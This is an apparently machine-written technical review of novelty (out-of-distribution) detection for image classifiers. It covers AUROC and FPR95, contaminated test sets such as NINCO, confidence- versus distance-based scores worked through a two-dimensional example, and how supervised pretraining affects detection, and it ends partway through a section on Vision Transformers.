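# How model size, pretraining data and pretraining objective affect novelty detection

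## What novelty detection measures and how it is tested

Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of spotting inputs unlike those a machine-learning model's developers prepared it for. The need is clearest with classifiers. An image classifier with a thousand labels assigns one of them to any picture, even a picture of something not on its list, and often does so with high confidence. A novelty detector works alongside the classifier and flags such pictures. The response to a flag depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions requesting human intervention, moving to a safe state and abstaining. Inputs of the kind used to fit the detector are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD, or novel.

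### Scores, thresholds and what counts as novel

A novelty detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, which is higher for more novel inputs. It flags $x$ if $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold, and accepts it otherwise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use this convention in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for the field. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the opposite sign and accept inputs with high scores, but the two conventions are equivalent. Nearly all the research concerns $S$. The operator chooses $\lambda$, and will set it low if missing a novel input is worse than raising a false alarm.

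Zhang and colleagues propose a formal definition of novelty, in which one distribution is OOD relative to another if some region holds practically all of its probability and practically none of the other's. Their example is a car photograph set against a dataset of animals. The definition would also cover blurry photographs of dogs if the training photographs were all sharp, but Zhang and colleagues classify by label, so the blurry dog remains ID because "dog" is one of the known categories. Still outputting "dog" for that photograph is a matter of robustness, which means staying accurate on shifted inputs. Novelty detection concerns new categories, which researchers call semantic shift, rather than changes in appearance, which they call covariate shift.

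Separate test sets measure robustness. According to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), ImageNet-C applies fifteen kinds of corruption at five severities, ImageNet-R consists of sketches, paintings and cartoons of known objects, and ImageNet-V2 tests for bias in how the original photographs were collected. All three show known classes, so a detector is wrong to flag their images as novel. Zhang and colleagues test for this mistake in what they call full-spectrum detection, where shifted ID images count as ID. All the methods they tried did considerably worse on it than on the standard task.

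Researchers also grade novel inputs by difficulty. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first edition of the suite, near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in meaning, while far-OOD sets also come from a visibly different image domain. This distinction works when the ID data are small photographs of ten kinds of object and the far-OOD data are handwritten digits. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied categories, Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the test sets by how poorly existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD sets are harder on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the sets were sorted.

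### Backbones and pretraining

Most current detectors work on features computed by a large neural network, the backbone, rather than on raw pixels. The backbone turns an image into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that summarises its content. A final linear layer can turn that vector into one number per class (the logits), which the softmax function rescales into probabilities that add up to 1. Confidence-based scores use the logits or the probabilities, while distance-based scores use how far the feature vector lies from those of ID inputs. Some detectors also need the class labels of the ID data; those that don't are called label-free.

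Developers usually pretrain a backbone on a larger collection than the ID data, using a task called the pretraining objective. They then either freeze the backbone and use its features unchanged, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on the ID data so that its features change. A frozen backbone still needs a classifier on top if the score depends on confidence. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, froze two large backbones and trained only a linear layer on their features, a set-up called a linear probe. A "novel" class is one absent from the ID label list, so the backbone may have seen many images of it in pretraining.

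Four kinds of pretraining objective are most common. In supervised pretraining, the network predicts labels that people have assigned, typically those of ImageNet-21k, whose 21,843 categories include the 1,000 in ImageNet-1k. Image-text contrastive pretraining, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, trains one encoder for images and one for captions so that an image is close to its own caption in a shared space and far from other captions. Self-supervised pretraining by contrast or self-distillation uses neither labels nor captions. The network learns to give matching features to altered views of the same image, and Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 are the best-known examples. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Some models combine these objectives. For example, EVA02-L, a backbone that does well in many comparisons, was pretrained with masked image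 modelling and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-1k labels.

### AUROC and FPR95

Most of the evidence is reported using two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Chance performance is 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

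Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95. Suppose detectors A and B both give twenty ID images novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and each also scores ten OOD images. Accepting only images that score below 20 keeps nineteen of the twenty ID images, which is 95%. Detector A gives eight of the OOD images a score of 30 and the other two a score of 10.5. The eight score higher than all twenty ID images and the two score higher than ten each, so the OOD image has the higher score in 160 + 20 = 180 of the 200 possible pairs, for an AUROC of 90%. Two of the ten OOD images score below 20, so FPR95 is 20%. Detector B gives all ten OOD images a score of 18.5. Each scores higher than eighteen ID images, which is again 180 pairs out of 200 and an AUROC of 90%. But all ten score below 20, so the detector accepts them all and FPR95 is 100%.

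AUROC averages over the whole ranking, whereas FPR95 depends on the few ID images that the detector scores as most novel. If their scores overlap with those of the novel images, a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of ID images also accepts many novel ones. The two measures can also rank real detectors differently. Bitterwolf and colleagues paired a ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with two scores and tested both on NINCO, a set of images from outside the ImageNet-1k classes. The distance-based Mahalanobis score had a better AUROC than the maximum softmax probability, the standard confidence-based baseline (90.9% against 87.9%), but a worse FPR95 (49.6% against 47.2%). The better score for this backbone therefore depends on the measure, and even with an AUROC above 90%, the Mahalanobis score accepts about half the novel images at the FPR95 threshold.

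FPR95 also has two conventions. Bitterwolf et al. and Rozumnyi et al. fix the share of ID inputs accepted at 95%, as in the worked example. Zhang et al. treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so they fix the share of OOD inputs caught at 95% and count ID inputs flagged by mistake as false positives. Under their convention, detector A would score 50% and detector B 10%, the reverse of the order above. FPR95 figures from the two conventions are therefore not directly comparable, while AUROC is the same under both.

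Sampling error in FPR95 is fairly small even with a test set of several hundred images. For a fixed threshold, FPR95 is a proportion, and Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that its standard error over $n$ OOD images is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For their own test set of 655 images, this is under 2 percentage points.

### The recurring test sets

The oldest pair in regular use is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten and a hundred classes. Researchers fit a detector to one and use the other as near-OOD data. Detection is harder when CIFAR-100 is ID and CIFAR-10 is novel. With small images, a detector can tell two datasets apart by their resolution and ignore what the pictures show. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) therefore shrink every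 image in their small-scale tests to the lowest resolution among the datasets before enlarging it to the size the backbone expects.

For larger tests, the ID data are either ImageNet-1k, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, or ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 of its classes that needs less compute. The table lists five OOD sets that are often used, grouped into near and far following Zhang and colleagues. The ID share is the fraction of images that Bitterwolf and colleagues found to be ID among 400 random images from each set, excluding unclear ones. The last column gives the FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured for EVA02-L with the best of 21 detectors on each set.

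| Test set | Content | Images | Group | ID images found | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 980 categories from ImageNet-21k | 49,000 | near | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| NINCO | 64 hand-checked classes | 5,879 | near | removed by hand | 16.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of surface pattern | 5,640 | far | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| OpenImages-O | varied photographs | 17,632 | far | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 10,000 | far | 2.5% | 1.2% |

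The backbone does worse on Textures than on NINCO, although Textures is supposedly far from ImageNet. The fifth column suggests that mislabelled images are the reason. On the four sets other than NINCO, the error closely follows the share of mislabelled images. A detector that correctly accepted every hidden ID image would have a measured error of about that size, even if it made no mistakes.

### Contamination, and why NINCO exists

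Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") because many out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets used with ImageNet-1k contain objects from ImageNet-1k classes. They examined eleven OOD sets then in use, plus a trimmed version of Textures. In all but iNaturalist and OpenImages-O, at least a fifth of the images showed such an object. The highest shares were 59.5% in Places, a set of scenes, and 57.0% in Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi.

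Some of the contamination is categorical, meaning that the supposedly novel class is itself an ImageNet class or part of one, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest is incidental, as when images in the Textures class "striped" show zebras, which are in-distribution. This happens often in that class.

The errors also penalise good detectors more than weak ones. One test photograph shows a flying fox, which is novel, in front of some oranges, which are ID. A Vision Transformer (ViT) recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a false acceptance. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the scene for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low, so this counted as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images, a ViT's false positive rate fell sharply, and more so with the Mahalanobis distance than with the softmax baseline. On the uncleaned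 Species set, over 85% of one strong detector's "false positives" contained ID objects.

For NINCO they inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses on screen as a reminder of the thousand classes, and dropped any image that showed or might show even part of an ID object. They interpreted class names broadly, so they did not count Sumatran orangutans as novel even though the ImageNet class "orangutan" has the scientific name of the Bornean species only. The 64 classes in NINCO include animals, plants, food and household objects. Results are usually summarized as the mean FPR95 over classes, but FPR95 varies widely between them. A ViT-B with the Mahalanobis distance averages 27.5%, with 0% on Franciscan wallflowers and 98% on Galápagos fur seals, which it confuses with the ImageNet class "sea lion".

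NINCO cleans only the OOD data, but the ID data can contain OOD images too. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked 2,597 ImageNet-1k validation images that an earlier relabelling effort had left without a class. They confirmed that 655 show something outside the thousand classes, returned 962 to the ID data and left 980 as ambiguous. The 655 make up 1.3% of the validation set, and FPR95 lets a detector reject only 5% of it. A detector that correctly scores these images as novel therefore uses about a quarter of its allowance on them, which raises its threshold. Used as a test set, the same images are the hardest of the fifteen sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared. EVA02-L accepts 65.0% of them at best.

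### Unit tests

Novel inputs include images from a dead camera as well as photographs of unfamiliar animals. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore added 17 synthetic "unit tests" of 400 images each: several sorts of noise, shuffled pixels, coloured stripes, and plain black, white, grey or single-colour images. Any competent detector should reject these images, so the researchers propose a pass mark instead of an average, with a detector failing a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

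Many detectors fail tests on far-OOD inputs, including some that do well on NINCO. Three of the best scores on NINCO, all of which use the feature vector, each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 backbones. A ConvNeXt-B with the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC above 90% on NINCO but accepted every black, white and grey image as ID. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, therefore require a good detector to pass both kinds of test.

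### The two open questions

Barkley and colleagues report that, across 59 pairings of backbone and task, label-free detection on frozen features improved with stronger backbones, and the choice of detector mattered less. The benefit of a larger backbone is less clear on the hardest images, a set of 655 from ImageNet's own validation set. On these, DINOv3-7B, with 6.7 billion parameters, reaches an FPR95 of 64.4%, against 65.0% for EVA02-L, with 305 million. The difference is well within the sampling error, even though DINOv3-7B has 22 times as many parameters. However, one backbone was frozen and the other fine-tuned, so the comparison does not isolate size.

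The best detection score can depend on how the model was pretrained. Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed that some of the most accurate classifiers in their survey, including four ViTs pretrained as CLIP models, were surprisingly poor at detection. Müller and Hein then compared 296 ViTs and found that distance scores gave the lowest error rates on NINCO after pretraining on ImageNet-21k labels, but confidence scores worked better after CLIP pretraining. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found that the same distance score can do well on one pretrained backbone and fail on another, and that models with classification accuracy more than ten points higher were often no better at detection.

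## Confidence-based and distance-based scores

A score that works on one backbone can fail on another because each score uses only part of the feature vector. Let $z$ be the feature vector of an input $x$. A linear classifier has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$, and the logit for that class is $f_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$. The softmax probability of class $c$ is $p_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$. As before, a higher score means a more novel input.

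### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a backbone outputs two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the ID data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs. The cats' features follow a Gaussian centered at $(2, 0)$ and the dogs' features follow one centered at $(-2, 0)$, both with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.04)$. So $z_1$ separates the classes and has a standard deviation of 1 within each, while $z_2$ has the same distribution for both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

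*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) gives the classifier that fits such data. If each class $c$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the correct class probabilities are a softmax over linear logits, with $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and $b_c = -\tfrac12 \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$. The bias also has a term for how common the class is, which makes no difference here. In the example, the logits are $2z_1 - 2$ for cats and $-2z_1 - 2$ for dogs, so neither depends on $z_2$.

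One novel input, point A, is at $(2, 1)$. It matches the average cat on $z_1$ but is five standard deviations from any class mean on $z_2$. Another, point B, is at $(0, 0)$, halfway between cats and dogs. As with FPR95, each score's cut-off accepts 95% of the cats and dogs.

### Confidence-based scores

The simplest confidence-based score uses the maximum softmax probability, usually shortened to MSP:

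$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline score for detecting novel inputs, but warned against reading it as a literal confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise to some digit with an average probability of 91%. The score still detected the noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

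In the example, A has a maximum softmax probability of $1/(1 + e^{-8}) \approx 0.9997$, the same as the average cat, and B has 0.5. The 95% cut-off is at a probability of about 0.85, so MSP flags B and accepts A.

MSP runs into trouble when there are many similar classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that a classifier may split its probability among several lookalike classes, so that a perfectly ordinary ID image gets a low maximum. They use the largest logit instead:

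$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_c f_c$$

With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With the 365 scene categories of Places365, average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%.

The third score, energy, combines all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, at the usual temperature of 1, as

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$$

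This is a smoothed version of the negative maximum logit. The three scores are related by $\log \max_c p_c = S_{\text{energy}}(x) + \max_c f_c$, so the maximum softmax probability depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph (ID) with an image of a house number (novel). The two images have maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of $-11.19$ and $-7.11$, which are much easier to tell apart. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, energy lowered the average FPR95 over six test sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets.

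Liu and colleagues argue that energy, unlike the softmax probability, is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. The example shows that this can fail. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the log-density of a feature vector is

$$\log p(z) = -S_{\text{energy}} - \tfrac12 z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + \text{constant}$$

The quadratic term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares cats with dogs, and the logits don't include it. Because that term is what makes A improbable, A has the same energy as the average cat, $-2.0$, although the density at A is about 270,000 times lower. More generally, adding the same number to all the logits of an input changes neither the probabilities nor the classification loss, so training on that loss does not determine the energy. Energy may track density in a trained network, but the loss does not guarantee it.

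All three scores need only a classifier head and some ID data for setting the threshold. Training the head normally requires class labels, but a CLIP-style model can produce logits by comparing an image with the class names. With two mirror-image classes, the three scores rank every point in the same order, so they all flag B and accept A.

### Distance-based scores

Lee and colleagues also introduced the standard distance-based score. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each ID class and measures the distance to the nearest one:

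$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all training features around their class means. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the score measure distance in standard deviations. The score requires class labels, a stored mean for each class and one stored matrix, but no classifier head.

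A is five standard deviations from the cat mean on $z_2$, so its squared distance is $1^2/0.04 = 25$. B is two standard deviations from both means on $z_1$, so its squared distance is 4. For two features, 95% of ID points lie within a squared distance of 5.99 of their own class mean. The cut-off is slightly lower because the score uses the distance to the nearest mean. The score therefore flags A and accepts B, which is the opposite of MSP.

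In their own tests, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as novel inputs. With 95% of ID images accepted, MSP detected 32.5% of the novel ones and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 54.5%. Their full method detected 96.4%, but it also perturbed each input slightly and combined distances from several layers. Later work mostly uses only the final features before the logits, which often fit the Gaussian assumption poorly. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths of feature vectors vary far more on many backbones than this assumption allows, and that scaling the vectors to unit length usually helps.

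The label-free version drops the classes and fits one Gaussian to all the ID features, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$S_{\text{global}}(x) = (z - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z - \mu_0)$$

The variance of $z_1$ is now 5, made up of 1 within each class and 4 between the two means, so $\Sigma_0 = \mathrm{diag}(5, 0.04)$. A scores $4/5 + 25 = 25.8$, above the cut-off of about 5. B scores 0, the lowest possible score, because it is at the overall mean, even though it resembles neither a cat nor a dog.

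Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, combine the two distances by subtracting one from the other:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = S_{\text{Maha}}(x) - S_{\text{global}}(x)$$

This relative Mahalanobis distance amounts to a likelihood ratio that compares how well the best class fits an input with how well the ID data as a whole fit it. A large distance that both Gaussians share cancels out. A scores $25 - 25.8 = -0.8$, the same as the average cat, and B scores $4 - 0 = 4$, above the cut-off of about 2.6. The relative distance therefore flags B and accepts A, as the confidence scores do. It still differs from them far out on $z_1$. For example, the softmax classifies a point at $(10, 0)$ as a cat with near certainty, but the point's relative distance is $64 - 20 = 44$.

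The k-nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the ID data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to unit length and store the vectors of the ID training images. The score of a new image is the distance from its vector to the $k$-th closest stored one:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat z = z / \lVert z \rVert$$

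The nearest-neighbour score needs neither labels nor a classifier head, but it requires storing the vectors of all ID training images, or of a sample of them. It also requires choosing $k$, which Sun and colleagues set to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. They avoided Gaussians because the features of each class failed a statistical test of normality. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over five test sets was 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance.

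Point B is at the origin and has no direction, so the example must use unscaled vectors. With 1,000 stored cats, 1,000 stored dogs and $k = 10$, the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.06 away from an average cat, 0.12 from B and 0.7 from A. The cut-off is roughly 0.2, so this score also flags A and accepts B. Enough slightly odd cats and dogs lie between the two clouds to give B close neighbours.

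### Why small-variance directions dominate the Mahalanobis distance

In the example, a shift of one unit adds 1 to the squared distance if it is along $z_1$ and 25 if it is along $z_2$. The same happens in any number of dimensions. The covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, and the variance of the ID features along $v_i$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Ren and colleagues write the distance to a class mean as a sum over these directions:

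$$(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad l_i = v_i^\top (z - \mu_c)$$

Dividing by $\lambda_i$ gives the most weight to the directions in which ID features vary least. For an ID input, $l_i^2$ averages $\lambda_i$, so every direction adds about 1 to the sum, however small its variance. Features typically have large variance in only a few directions, so nearly all of the sum comes from small-variance directions.

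Mahalanobis distance can hide novel inputs because it sums contributions from all feature directions. If a ViT-B backbone has 768 Gaussian features, the squared distance of an in-distribution input averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A novel input that doubles the usual contribution in 20 large-variance directions and looks normal in the others raises the sum by only 20, about half a standard deviation, so the detector will usually miss it.

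Ren and colleagues found this pattern with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as novel. Novel images had clearly larger distances than ID images in the 120 directions of largest variance, but about the same distances in the remaining directions. The remaining directions made up a large part of the total distance, and AUROC was 75.0%. The class Gaussians and the global Gaussian are almost identical in these directions, so subtracting the global distance nearly cancelled their contribution, and AUROC rose to 81.1%. The gain was larger on a frozen ViT-B, from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance was slightly better than the relative one (94.4% against 93.1%). They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that do not help to separate classes.

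Small-variance directions can also carry the signal, as they do for point A. If ID images vary very little in some direction, a novel image that moves even slightly along it stands out. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the error rates of several backbones using only some of the eigenvectors. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels got its best FPR95 mostly from the directions of smallest variance. The relative distance would cancel whatever part of that signal the class and global Gaussians share, as it cancels the 25 for point A. Barkley and colleagues use a milder correction in their label-free detector, adding a small constant to every eigenvalue to limit how much weight any direction can get.

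### ViM, a hybrid score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from what each family leaves out. A logit is unaffected by any movement of the feature vector perpendicular to all the class weights, which is how A escapes. Distances to the ID data as a whole ignore the classes, which is how B escapes the label-free score. ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses both kinds of information. It keeps the $D$ directions in which ID features are largest and takes the length $r$ of the part of the feature vector that lies outside them, known as the residual. Up to a change of scale that does not affect the ranking, the score is

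$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha r - \log \sum_c e^{f_c}$$

The second term is the energy. The constant $\alpha$ is the average maximum logit of ID training images divided by their average residual, which puts the two terms on a similar scale. ViM needs a classifier head and ID features, but no labels beyond those used to train the head. On BiT, a large convolutional network, ViM's average AUROC over four test sets was 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best competing score.

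In the example, $D = 1$ keeps $z_1$, so the residual is the absolute value of $z_2$, and $\alpha$ is about 12.7. A scores 10.7, well above the cut-off of about 4, so ViM flags it. B scores 1.3, so ViM accepts it. Energy alone would flag B, but adding the residual makes the scores of ordinary cats and dogs vary more, which raises the cut-off from 1 to 4. ViM also accepts the point at $(10, 0)$, which has a residual of zero and a very large cat logit.

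### Which score suits which novel inputs

The table gives the results for every score, with the average cat for comparison.

| Score | Needs | Average cat (2, 0) | A (2, 1) | B (0, 0) | 95% cut-off | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | classifier head | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.5 | 0.15 | B |
| Maximum logit | classifier head | −2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | B |
| Energy | classifier head | −2.0 | −2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | B |
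| Mahalanobis | labels, ID features | 0 | 25 | 4 | just under 6 | A |
| Relative Mahalanobis | labels, ID features | −0.8 | −0.8 | 4 | 2.6 | B |
| Label-free Mahalanobis | ID features | 0.8 | 25.8 | 0 | about 5 | A |
| k-nearest neighbours | stored ID features | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.12 | about 0.2 | A |
| ViM | classifier head, ID features | −2.0 | 10.7 | 1.3 | about 4 | A |

No score flags both points. Confidence scores miss novelty in directions the classifier does not use. Plain distance scores miss novelty that lies within the normal spread of the ID data, even when it falls between two classes. Relative distance misses novelty that is equally unusual for one class and for the ID data as a whole.

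Real test sets show the same trade-off. On Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted only 9.2% of house numbers as ID, while energy accepted 54.4%. On photographs of places, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 83.5% and energy 42.8%. Both tests used the same network and ID data, and differed only in where the novel images lay relative to the ID features.

A backbone therefore affects detection in two ways. It determines whether novel images lie between the known classes, where confidence is low, or far from them in directions along which ID images vary little, where distance is high. It also determines how tightly each class clusters. If the standard deviation of $z_1$ within cats and dogs were 0.5 instead of 1, the squared distance of B would be 16, and the Mahalanobis distance would flag both points.

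## Supervised pretraining on labelled images

Supervised pretraining gives images with the same label similar features and tends to remove differences unrelated to the label. The similar features usually help novelty detection, but losing the other differences can hurt it.

### How labels shape features

For an image with label $y$, the usual training loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the feature vector $z$ is

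$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sum_c p_c w_c - w_y$$

Training moves $z$ in the opposite direction, towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from those of the classes the classifier confuses it with. In the example with cats and dogs, the weight vectors are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$. A cat at $(0, 0.3)$ has a cat probability of 50% and gets a push of size 2 along $z_1$. A cat at $(1, 0.3)$ has a cat probability of 98%, so its push is only about 0.07. The doglike cats therefore move closer to the others, which makes the class tighter along $z_1$.

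The loss does not push either cat along $z_2$, so it does not train the backbone to preserve that feature. Developers also usually apply weight decay, which pulls all the network's weights slightly towards zero at each training step. Features that do not help predict the label therefore tend to shrink.

The end point of this process is called neural collapse, which classifiers often reach late in training, according to *BootOOD* (2025). In this state, the features of each class concentrate around the class mean, the means spread out at nearly equal angles, and the classifier's weight vectors line up with the means. Tight classes make distances more informative, as the example of point B showed.

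A detector cannot use information the backbone has discarded. If every training image comes from one domain, such as one kind of medical scan, then no label depends on the domain and the backbone may stop representing it. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), this made some images from clearly different domains hard to detect. For the Colon dataset, the confidence-based score ReAct, which caps large feature values before computing the energy, had an FPR95 of 39.0% on novel images from the same domain but 61% on images from other domains. Adding a separate domain filter reduced the out-of-domain error in every case.

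A backbone trained to distinguish the thousands of categories in ImageNet-21k has to keep much more detail than one trained on ten or a hundred. This is one reason to expect a backbone pretrained on many labels to detect novelty better than one trained only on the ID data.

### The CIFAR result of 2021

By early 2021, the best AUROC with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as novel was about 85%. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised it to 96% in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned all the layers of public Vision Transformers, pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels, on CIFAR-100. They didn't use data augmentation because they found that it made the features worse. They scored the test images with two existing methods, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, so the improvement came from the backbone.

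They repeated the experiment with other architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and with the two datasets swapped. BiT is a convolutional ResNet, MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor attention, and R50+ViT-B is a Vision Transformer that takes its input from a ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in each direction.

| Backbone | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ID: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 ID: MSP | CIFAR-10 ID: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 ID: MSP |
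|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% | 95.5% | 85.9% |
| BiT R101x3 | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% | 94.6% | 85.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| ViT-B | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| R50+ViT-B | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% | 98.5% | 97.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance beat MSP in every row. Accuracy does not explain the differences in detection between backbones, since the larger BiT was slightly more accurate than ViT-B on CIFAR-100 but more than five points worse at detection with either score. Fort and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps Transformers and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. Backbones pretrained on the same labels can therefore differ considerably in how useful their features are for detection.

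To find out how much the labels contributed, they also fine-tuned a ViT-B from DINO, which they describe as pretrained on ImageNet-21k without labels. It reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so for a fair comparison they stopped fine-tuning the label-pretrained ViT-B early, at 88.7%. The label-pretrained network had a higher AUROC with both the Mahalanobis distance (93.1% against 88.8%) and MSP (88.8% against 81.3%). The two checkpoints came from different training recipes, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. With the Mahalanobis distance, the network pretrained without labels still beat the earlier record of 85%.

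Fine-tuning was also important. Fort and colleagues plotted the features of two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, together with CIFAR-10 automobiles as the novel class. In a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, the three groups overlapped. The pretrained ViT separated them before any fine-tuning, but its Mahalanobis distances did not clearly identify the automobiles as novel. After fine-tuning, the classes formed tight clusters and the automobiles had large distances. The ImageNet-21k images used to pretrain the backbone probably included cars.

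AUROC was 99.0% on Textures and 97.8% on house numbers, but only 94.0% on Places365 scenes, lower than the 96% on CIFAR-10. When set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the detector still wrongly flagged 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images, or 37.7% with MSP.

Some of these errors come from the datasets. The CIFAR-10 images that looked most like ID data included a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer", and automobiles and trucks that resembled the CIFAR-100 classes "bus" and "streetcar". Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves on 3,780 images, in the easier direction of picking out the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They averaged an AUROC of 95.9%, while their best model scored 98.5% in that direction.

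### Adding a few labelled outliers

Operators may already have a few examples of the novel inputs they expect. Fort and colleagues tested how much such examples help, using the R50+ViT-B backbone. They kept its features fixed and trained a linear classifier on the 100 ID classes from CIFAR-100 and the ten novel classes from CIFAR-10, repeating the few novel images to balance the classes. They counted an image as novel if the total probability of the ID classes was low.

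Giving the classifier one image from each of the ten novel classes raised AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%. Ten images per class raised it to 99.5%, and a hundred to 99.7%. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the same backbone reached only 88.7% with one image per class and 95.7% with ten. The fine-tuned features form tight clusters, so a few examples are enough for the classifier to locate the novel classes. After fine-tuning, it also mattered less whether the outliers had their own class labels or shared a single "novel" label.

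However, the novel test images came from the same ten classes as the examples, so the experiment measures how quickly a classifier can learn a known kind of novelty. The gain would probably be smaller for kinds the operator did not anticipate.

### Good on photographs, poor on noise

The CIFAR experiments used small images and a handful of backbones. Müller and Hein compared 296 Vision Transformers, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k labels. Of these, 222 were trained from scratch with supervision on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, using different settings for data augmentation, dropout and weight decay. The other 74 started from CLIP. They tested each model on both NINCO and the 17 synthetic unit tests.

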